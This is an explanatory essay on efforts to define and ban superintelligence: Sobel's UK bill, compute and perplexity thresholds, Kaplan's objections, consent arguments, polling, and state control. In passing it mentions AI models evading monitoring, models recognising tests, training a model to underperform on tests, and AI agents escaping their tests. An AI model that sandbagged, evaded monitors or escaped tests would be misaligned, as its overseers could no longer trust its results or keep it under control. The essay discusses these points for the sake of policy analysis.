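Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, get round or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not compare the system with human intelligence.

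Like the second American test, this definition is based on power, which gives odd results. A system that outdid every scientist alive would be legal if it could not threaten those four bodies. An adaptive hacking program that could disable every police control room in the country might be a superintelligence even if it couldn't do basic arithmetic. ControlAI had defined the word differently a little earlier. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* records a proposed amendment, also backed by Sobel, that would give the government an emergency off switch. Under that amendment, a superintelligence had to be able to compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. The hacking program would probably not meet the last requirement.

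Most of the bill is about what comes before superintelligence. It names four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. A developer commits an offence by intentionally working towards superintelligence or by recklessly disregarding the risk of producing it. If the developer's work has materially improved one of the four skills, a court must presume that the risk was substantial. The prosecution would still have to show that the developer failed to give the risk due consideration, or went ahead when a reasonable person would not have.

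That presumption could apply broadly. A model that gets better at finding bugs in its user's code also gets better at finding them in other people's, so a company could improve a precursor skill while meaning only to build a programming assistant. The draft partly addresses this by requiring ministers to make rules about harmless abilities that are likely to carry over into dangerous ones, and by requiring the burden on a developer to be proportionate to the risk.

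The draft also makes automated AI research an offence in itself, with the same penalties as building a superintelligence. AI research counts as automated only if no person specified or approved the objectives and methods before each material stage. The draft's section on dangerous skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its section on automated research has no such wording. A company might therefore stay within the law by having an employee approve plans she has barely read.

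Under the bill, people convicted of developing superintelligence could get life in prison. Companies would face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally have to order the destruction of the models, data and hardware involved. Neither good intentions nor following a voluntary safety code would be a defence. The bill would also apply to the government. But it doesn't cover work carried out wholly abroad, so it wouldn't apply to a company that trained its model in Texas with an entirely Texan staff.

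On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill. They also asked him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. It was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). As of mid-October it had not introduced the binding rules for leading AI developers that Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs). Rough defines superintelligence as AI with a greater intellectual capacity than humans, a definition that has almost nothing in common with the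 one in Sobel's bill.

Parliament set the second reading, normally a bill's first full debate, for Friday 13 November, but the bill may not be debated that day. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law, and such bills are listed behind others on Fridays. If time runs out before the House reaches one, a single MP can block it that day by shouting "object". Pinsent Masons notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law.

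### Counting computing operations

A threshold on training computation avoids many of these arguments, because a developer can calculate the total before training begins. A chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second would need about 317 years to perform $10^{25}$ of them, and 10,000 such chips running at full speed would need less than twelve days. An inspector can count chips and read electricity meters without having to define intelligence.

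Choosing the number is harder. The Sanders-Casar pause begins at $10^{25}$ operations, while the Hawley-Blumenthal act sets its threshold for advanced AI at $10^{26}$. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays a statement by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that training most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations each, and in many cases far fewer. Even the higher threshold would therefore miss these models, including some that were the most capable of their time.

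The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, proposed much lower limits in a draft treaty of November 2025. The treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI with superhuman abilities sufficient to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. It would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require monitoring of those above $10^{22}$. It would also prohibit more than $10^{23}$ operations of further training on an existing model, because a developer could otherwise stay under the main limit by starting from someone else's model. Countries would have to register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, high-end chips from 2022. Sixteen H100s at full speed would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week and the prohibition threshold in about two years.

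MIRI's limits would cover many systems that nobody considers dangerous. The drafters accept this because no one knows how much computing power superintelligence needs. Any fixed limit also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a developer can get the same capability from a tenth of the operations after about two years. The treaty therefore also restricts some research into more efficient training, although this research is much harder to inspect than a data center.

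### Perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed measuring what the computing power achieves. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing and code, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, and lower perplexity means better prediction.

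Suppose the test text has three tokens. Before seeing each one, the model gave the correct token a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. The log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, is the average of the logarithms with the sign reversed:

$$-\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\ln \tfrac{1}{2} + \ln \tfrac{1}{4} + \ln \tfrac{1}{8}\right) \approx 1.39$$

The perplexity is $e^{1.39}$, or about 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

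In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki argued that most of what modern AI can do comes from the single process of learning to predict, so developers should track it and base shared safety standards on it. He published OpenAI's log-perplexity scores even though they would show competitors where the company stood. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

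Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a proposal for "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to the current practice of reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. OpenAI has since built its wider proposal around this idea.

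There may be little time to choose a first limit. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 scores for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with nearly three years at the older rate.

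The scores come from a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, and OpenAI admits that the set is small. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, suspects the measurement itself may have produced the sudden bend. thezvi doubts this but thinks it's possible.

Like Legg and Hutter's measure, perplexity has no comparison group. A human score would not help set the limit, because people are much worse than even fairly old language models at predicting the next token. A perplexity limit is useful only if particular scores reliably correspond to particular dangers. Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment thezvi reproduces, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores.

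Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the score per token. Suppose two companies' models predict the same 100-word passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of the probabilities they assign add up to 120 for each. If the first model splits the passage into 130 tokens and the second into 180, their log-perplexities are 0.92 and 0.67, and only the second has crossed a limit of 0.70. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this problem, provided both companies tested on the same text and neither had trained on it.

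### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but raised three objections to using it as a limit.

Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and gets rewards for doing well. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on an overall capability index that Anthropic uses internally. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists these examples:

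| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly identical losses, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had about the same loss, while their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. thezvi notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which also supports the objection.

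Kaplan also argued that developers could game the measure with almost no downside. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, a company could change how it trains a model to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. If the test text were computer code, for example, the company might leave some code out of pretraining and teach it during reinforcement learning instead.

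His last objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and evidence suggests that flawed ones helped cause some recent incidents. This objection is probably the strongest of the three, because a company could shift its effort to reinforcement learning without breaking the rules.

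Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but each has a weakness. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. An index built from benchmarks would need constant updating. Developers can also forecast a model's loss before training it, but they have to train it to find out whether it can evade a monitor, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them. Kaplan seems right that loss can't serve alone, but it might still work well as an early warning that a developer should run the more expensive tests.

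Whoever runs those tests would need access to models that are not publicly available. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's charts included unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

### What each line would catch

| Definition or measure | What it would catch | What it would miss | How a developer could evade it |
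|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar summary: matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks | Superintelligence, AGI and probably leading models already on sale | Narrow systems, however dangerous | Argue that "human" means the best expert |
| Sanders-Casar bill: beats humans in most domains | The same, with more doubt about models on sale | A system superhuman in hacking and biology but poor at most other things | Dispute the list of domains, or train a model to be weak in some of them |
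| Sanders-Casar: able to disempower humanity | Systems powerful enough to take control | Capable systems that could not do it alone | Avoid running the tests that would provide evidence |
| Hawley-Blumenthal: human-level, autonomous and able to modify itself | Capable agents that work for long periods | Brilliant systems that only answer questions | Sell the model without the software that lets it act alone, and deny that adding it is easy |
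| Sobel's bill: able to defeat the British state's security bodies | Powerful systems, and perhaps some narrow hacking tools | Superintelligent research systems that pose no such threat | Do all the work abroad, or have staff approve automated research without reading it |
| Sanders-Casar pause: $10^{25}$ operations | Large training runs, before they start | Small, efficient models | Improve the algorithms, or build on an existing model |
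| MIRI's draft treaty: $10^{24}$ operations, with monitoring from $10^{22}$ | Nearly all leading models, and many harmless ones | Superintelligence from a far more efficient method | Hide chips, or spread a run over many small unregistered clusters |
| A perplexity limit | Advances in pretraining, including more efficient algorithms | Gains from reinforcement learning | Make the loss look worse, or move the effort to reinforcement learning |
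| Kaplan's additional measures | Gains from every stage of training | Abilities that no test covers | Train a model to do badly on the tests, or fail to notice that it is doing so deliberately |

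## The view that nobody may build it without public consent

Many supporters of the bills in Washington and London start from a moral claim that does not depend on how anybody drafts a law. They hold that a company has no right to build superintelligence unless the people who would have to live with it agree. In its strongest form, the argument has five steps:

1. A developer has declared that it intends to build a system that would outperform humanity at nearly all cognitive tasks.
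2. Such a system would bring power over everyone, and either the system or its owner would hold that power.
3. The developer foresees this.
4. Nobody may impose such a change on other people, or a serious risk of it, without their agreement.
5. Pursuing the aim is therefore already a political act, and the developer needs a mandate from the public before going further.

The argument applies even if building superintelligence would have good results. A general may not invade a neighbouring country just because he believes he could run it better. By the same reasoning, a developer that expects superintelligence to cure every disease still needs the public's consent to build it.

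The argument needs a demanding definition, though. A machine that beats each expert separately might give its owner about as much power as a very large company has, and nobody expects a world vote before someone founds a large company. Mary-Anne Williams, a professor at UNSW Sydney who supports a ban, has used two definitions. In Asia Times, she described systems that significantly outperform all humans. In *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race*, she described the companies' goal as AI that surpasses "the collective intelligence of humanity". The argument is much stronger if that is their goal. There is a large, separate dispute about whether even this much capability would bring power, and people also contest the argument's other steps.

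### Who makes the argument

The best-known version of this view is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". At the launch, the institute complained that companies were going ahead without "broad public consent".

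Fortune (2025) counted more than 1,000 signatories at the launch. The Future of Life Institute has since counted 71,390, including 5,000 who signed through the campaign group Ekō. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The AI Safety Newsletter called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

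The Statement is narrower than the institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi, who signed the Statement, writes that it covers only work with a substantial chance of producing a superintelligence, not ordinary AI.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the institute, had argued for this at greater length in *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that a decision this momentous and irreversible should be "made deliberately by humanity as a whole", and not by default in a race between companies and nations. He would eventually let humanity build superintelligence, but only with strong safety guarantees and after "a meaningful global dialogue" (*The choice before us*, Keep the Future Human). When world leaders called for restraint at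 the United Nations in September 2026, Aguirre welcomed the call but asked for practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states their view. Soares supported the Statement, though he would have written it differently. ControlAI wants elected lawmakers to refuse consent on the public's behalf, and wrote Alex Sobel's bill for that purpose. ControlAI, trade unions, Christian groups and the Progressive Democrats of America all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI. Signers of Team Human's *#TeamHuman* petition, which popular video creators are promoting, ask only for a global slowdown through international agreements.

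In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, the philosopher Émile Torres writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have never asked people whether they want these systems, and calls this "a form of tyranny". Torres also recalls that in 2016 OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke of letting much of the world elect representatives to a governance board.

These people fear different things. Yudkowsky and Soares fear the AI itself. Torres is sceptical that AI will kill everyone and mostly fears its owners, who might use a working superintelligence to upload their minds, entrench their power and leave everyone else behind. Aguirre fears both. He expects AI run by a handful of giant companies to absorb much of social and economic life, and then to take power from the companies too.

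If a superintelligence always obeyed the company that owned it, Torres would object as strongly as ever, but Yudkowsky and Soares would lose their main reason for objecting. If it belonged to an elected world assembly but nobody could control it, much of Torres's objection would no longer apply, because the assembly would have a public mandate. Yudkowsky and Soares would still expect everyone to die, because public consent does not make a machine safe.

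In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of American adults were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

### Foreseeing and intending

The argument requires only that a developer foresee gaining power over others, so it still applies to one that says it doesn't want that power. Philosophers have long distinguished foreseeing an outcome from intending it. A doctor who prescribes chemotherapy foresees that the patient's hair will fall out but does not intend it. One test of intention is whether the plan would have failed if the outcome had not occurred, and the treatment has not failed if the patient keeps her hair. By this test, a developer that wants to cure diseases does not intend to dominate anyone, since it would be just as pleased to achieve the cures without domination.

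The answer changes if the plan relies on power. If a developer plans to use its system to stop every rival from building another, because it thinks the rivals would be careless, then it intends to control other people, however reluctantly, because that control is its method.

Some people think the distinction between intending a result and foreseeing it matters little for responsibility. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick counted every consequence that a person foresees as certain or probable as part of what that person intends. English criminal law is less strict. Since the 1998 case *Woollin*, a jury may find that a defendant intended a death if it was virtually certain to result from his actions and he knew that.

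Developers have foreseen something terrible as possible, but not as virtually certain. In 2015, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He has also warned in OpenAI's principles that a handful of companies could hold the power. The closer legal idea is therefore recklessness, which roughly means knowingly taking a risk that a reasonable person would not take.

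A developer cannot escape a charge of recklessness by saying it meant well, which helps the critics. But it could try to defend itself without public consent by showing that the risk is justified. An ambulance driver who goes through a red light knows the risk and does not ask the other drivers first, but she has a good enough reason. If a developer made the same defence, the argument would be about benefits and dangers instead of permission.

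Torres offers a different comparison in Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence*. Tom, an amateur chemist, tells his neighbour that his latest experiment might help cure cancer, or might level their apartment building. The neighbour calls the police. Torres thinks the call is justified, even though Tom may be lying or deluded, because his claim is alarming enough.

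A developer's own warning doesn't seem enough to create a duty to the public, because the warning also has to be believable. If Tom said that his piano practice might level the building, nobody would take away his piano. AI developers' warnings are more believable than Tom's because Hinton and Bengio, who don't run AI companies, give similar ones. Relying on what developers say also rewards silence, since a company that foresees the danger and keeps quiet would owe the public less than one that speaks up. It makes more sense to base the duty on what a competent developer ought to foresee.

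Consent might not settle Tom's case either. Even if all his neighbours agreed to the experiment, the fire department would still shut it down.

### Technologies that nobody voted on

The claim that nobody may impose a risk on others without their agreement can't be true of every risk. A woman who drives to work slightly endangers every pedestrian she passes, and she can't ask them all. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that people may expose others to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that also benefits the people exposed. Driving arguably qualifies, because most people benefit from roads and drivers are legally required to carry insurance. Superintelligence might qualify one day, but no such system exists for it yet.

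Large changes don't always need permission either. One reader of thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met the Statement's conditions. Very few have. Cars, container ships and the internet changed life almost everywhere without anyone seeking the world's agreement. In July 1945, the Manhattan Project's physicists set off the first atomic bomb without asking anyone else, having correctly worked out that it would not ignite the atmosphere.

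Aguirre answers that governments do limit some technologies, and his examples include nuclear technology, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans. The bioengineering case is a close precedent for the Statement. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit on gene editing said it would be irresponsible to make genetic changes that a child would pass on to descendants until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the use was appropriate. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls anyway, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

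More often, governments have set limits after the damage began. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, 18 years after the first explosion. In 1987, governments agreed to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, after a hole had already formed over Antarctica. In both cases the damage was slow enough for governments to negotiate limits in time, and no chemical company could stop the negotiations. A developer or machine with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to. This is the best reason to ask permission before building superintelligence, even though nobody did so for cars, and it depends entirely on the claim that capability brings power.

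### Replies to the Statement

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, became the Statement's most prominent critic and later debated it with Max Tegmark, the institute's president, on a show hosted by Shapira. According to thezvi, Ball called the Statement counterproductive and silly. His main objection was that a worldwide ban would need a global enforcer, which he feared would have almost unchecked power. He thought people find the Statement pleasant to sign because it leaves out enforcement.

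If a ban needed a powerful global body to enforce it, that would be a problem for anyone who argues from consent, because the world's people have not agreed to such a body either. But a ban may not need one. A respondent named Simeon pointed out that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects nuclear plants in many countries without being a world government.

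Ball's case is stronger if the ban has to stop everyone. Neither the Sanders-Casar bill nor Sobel's would apply to a foreign company working wholly abroad. MIRI's draft treaty tries to cover such companies by having governments monitor even small clusters of chips. This monitoring would be fairly intrusive, but still far from unchecked power.

Several people replied that a statement of values need not be a plan. The writer Scott Alexander argued that people can first establish that they care about something and then work out policies. Tegmark gave the example of child labour, which campaigners rightly wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to implement. The bills of 2026 suggest that both men were partly right, since legislators turned the general demand into legal drafts within a year but had great trouble defining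 superintelligence.

Ball also disliked the condition about safety. He said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply opposed superintelligence forever, and he didn't see how existing research could continue under a ban that lasted until someone had shown superintelligence to be safe. His objection surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who assumed that the drafters had included the condition to win over people like Ball.

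The condition is difficult to meet for a machine like I. J. Good's. If the only convincing evidence that people can control such a machine comes from building one, scientists may never reach a consensus beforehand, in which case the temporary ban would become permanent. thezvi doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. That standard is more practical, but someone would have to decide what level is acceptable.

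Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and described the Statement as a "Stop AI" letter. thezvi noted that Krishnan doesn't expect even AGI soon. If he is right, a ban on superintelligence would interfere with very little of what companies are doing. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) adds that trying to halt technological progress is futile. Even if that is true, the fact that a rival would build superintelligence anyway is a weak argument that a developer is allowed to build it.

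In an interview with Wiblin, Ball said that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", meaning that the people have an impulse and the government responds. This normally works well because voters can see what a technology does before they decide about it, but it works badly for a change they could not reverse. By Ball's own account, the public may already have had its impulse. Kokotajlo remembers people at OpenAI saying that they had to "sell the public on AGI", or the public would be angry and wouldn't let them build it.

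### Who could give consent

If everyone affected has to consent, any one of more than eight billion people can block the project, and infants cannot consent at all. No government requires unanimous consent from its people. A majority vote is more realistic, but the people who are outvoted have not consented. "Consent" in this argument therefore has to mean something weaker, namely approval through a procedure that people accept even when they lose, as they do in a national election.

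The world has no such procedure. The US Congress represents about 4% of humanity. In the United Nations General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with 1.4 billion. Many delegates also represent unelected governments. The Statement does not specify whose buy-in counts or what share of the public must agree for it to be strong. The kind of dialogue Aguirre wants could inform a decision, but people would still need a way to make it.

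Countries have occasionally voted on a single technology. In 1978, Austria held a referendum on whether to switch on a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, near Vienna. About 50.5% voted no, the losing side accepted the result, and the plant never opened. But the voters knew what a power station was, and this one stood idle while they decided, whereas a finished superintelligence might act before a vote was complete.

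Developers may still need permission to build superintelligence even if nobody is able to give it. Similarly, a builder may not knock down a house with eight billion owners just because they can't hold a meeting. But waiting can also harm people who never agreed to it, such as a patient whose disease a superintelligence might have cured. Humanity can reverse a decision to wait more easily than a decision to build, but the reversal may come too late for that patient.

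Americans do not seem to insist on deciding directly. When Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, asked in 2025 who should determine whether and how companies develop superhuman AI, the most popular answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, followed by technology companies. Elected politicians might struggle to provide a mandate. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by the AP-NORC polling centre in which 39% of adults trusted neither main party to do a good job on AI.

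### What Americans tell pollsters

Without a vote, campaigners rely on polls. They most often cite Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, could outmanoeuvre human organisations and might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

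Of these respondents, 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it can be made safe and controlled, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Together they make up the 64% that campaigners quote. The equivalent figure was eight points lower, at 56%, when the question was about expert-level AI, which would perform about as well as skilled professionals.

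The institute's other often-cited figure is less solid. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) puts support for the status quo at only 5%, and Tegmark took this to mean that 95% of Americans don't want a race. But the 5% includes only people who want development "as quickly as possible". In Bryson Gillette's full results, 16% would let companies develop superhuman AI either that fast or through normal business processes. About 11% of adults are therefore content with ordinary commercial development, yet Tegmark counts them as opponents. Another 16% had no clear position.

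Some respondents may also have misunderstood the questions. When asked about reasons not to develop superhuman AI, 23% rated human extinction a bad reason. A few of them may consider extinction too unlikely to matter, but others probably meant that extinction is bad. The three most popular approaches also included both regulating AI "like pharmaceuticals" and regulating it "like software", although governments regulate drugs far more strictly than most software.

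Pollsters asked again in September 2026, after news of AI agents escaping their tests. Bryson Gillette's survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

| Poll | Respondents | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | How developers should proceed with superhuman AI | 30% never, 34% only once confirmed safe, 16% by normal business or faster |
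| Bryson Gillette, September 2026, from Mousicos | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed; 61% expected humans to keep little or no control |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | What American AI companies should do | 30% stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, September 2026, from Labow | 2,140 adults | The pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, about 25% right, 8% too slow |

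AP-NORC's 64% does little to confirm the 64% from the year before, because the two questions have little in common. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about her job and have no opinion about superintelligence. Among Democrats, 76% said AI is moving too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans.

The answer choices also affect poll results. When Quinnipiac offered slowing down as an option, more people chose it than stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. This counts against Torres's view that the public would probably end the whole enterprise if it had a vote. The 58% who opposed superintelligence in 2026 were asked about companies, so some of them might accept a government project.

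Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) gives a higher figure, but it appeared on 10 September, 13 days before the sponsors introduced the bill, so the voters polled can only have been judging an outline of it.

Even adding detail to a poll question can change the answers. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* cites an earlier poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in which 72% of Americans wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. In a more detailed version of the question, 72% still wanted to slow it down, but 15% wanted to speed it up. The added detail may have helped unsure people decide. Consent is supposed to be informed, so pollsters are right to explain what they are asking about, but it is hard to explain superintelligence in a paragraph without swaying people.

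None of these polls shows majority support for companies building superintelligence now, but the 2025 survey suggests that Americans might agree to it later. Support would rise from 16% to 50% of adults if scientists confirmed that people could control superintelligence and the 34% who were waiting for this then agreed. It would reach 66% if everyone with no clear position also agreed, but the 30% who said "never" would still have to live with the result.

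## The view that states must control any such project

Some writers care less about who permits a superintelligence than about who would control it once it is built. They think no government can let a private firm own something more powerful than the government's own forces. If they are right, a firm that is serious about its stated aim of building one should expect the state to take over the project, whatever the public thinks of it.

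### Something stronger than an army

Two American newsletter writers made this argument in March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, published in his newsletter Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith starts from the premise that a state must have a monopoly on the use of force. Americans may own guns, but not tanks with working main guns, let alone nuclear bombs. People in the AI industry expect their systems to become at least as powerful as a nuclear bomb, so Smith thinks a company that demands full control of such a system is in effect asking to keep a bomb. He writes that if Anthropic alone had an obedient superintelligence, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, would be "the Emperor of Earth", and that if several companies each had one, their heads would be warlords. Smith, a friend of Amodei's, thinks such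 a company can only try to overthrow the nation-state or submit to it, and he recommends submitting.

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, calls his own version "much more basic and brutal". In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he takes literally Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If a private company had developed nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the American military, he argues, the government would have had every incentive to destroy it. He concludes that unless Anthropic accepts a subordinate position, the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. Thompson does not want Anthropic destroyed, and he grants that current models are nowhere near rivalling the military, but his argument is about where Amodei says they are heading.

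This view is mostly a prediction. Thompson thinks people with guns won't tolerate an independent power, and might not tolerate one even if they were in the wrong. Thompson also quotes with approval a moral argument from Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, that voters can remove elected leaders but not corporate executives. A developer could expect states to take control without agreeing that they should.

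History supports the prediction that states will take control, but not that they will do so quickly. By 1803 the East India Company, a British trading firm, had an army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's own. Parliament put the company's political affairs under a government board in 1784, but let it keep its army until 1858, after much of that army had mutinied. If a developer could gain a decisive strategic advantage within months, a government that moved this slowly would be too late. To act early enough, it would have to rely on forecasts and on what developers say they intend.

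Like the argument from consent, the argument for state control depends on a demanding definition of superintelligence. Smith and Thompson both assume a system that soldiers could not stop by cutting off its electricity.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He called it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a start-up develop superintelligence. He thought the companies might work for the state much as Lockheed Martin does, with their best researchers in a secure facility, so outright nationalisation would not be necessary. The chemical company DuPont had a similar role in the Manhattan Project, building and running the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus one dollar. The dates Aschenbrenner predicted have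 not passed, but private companies still run the leading American projects.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute that Smith and Thompson were responding to is the best available test of the argument. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to drop two. It wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

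Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons. He also said surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Amodei refused, and pointed out that one threat treated the company as a danger and the other treated its product as essential. On the 27th President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing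 business with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

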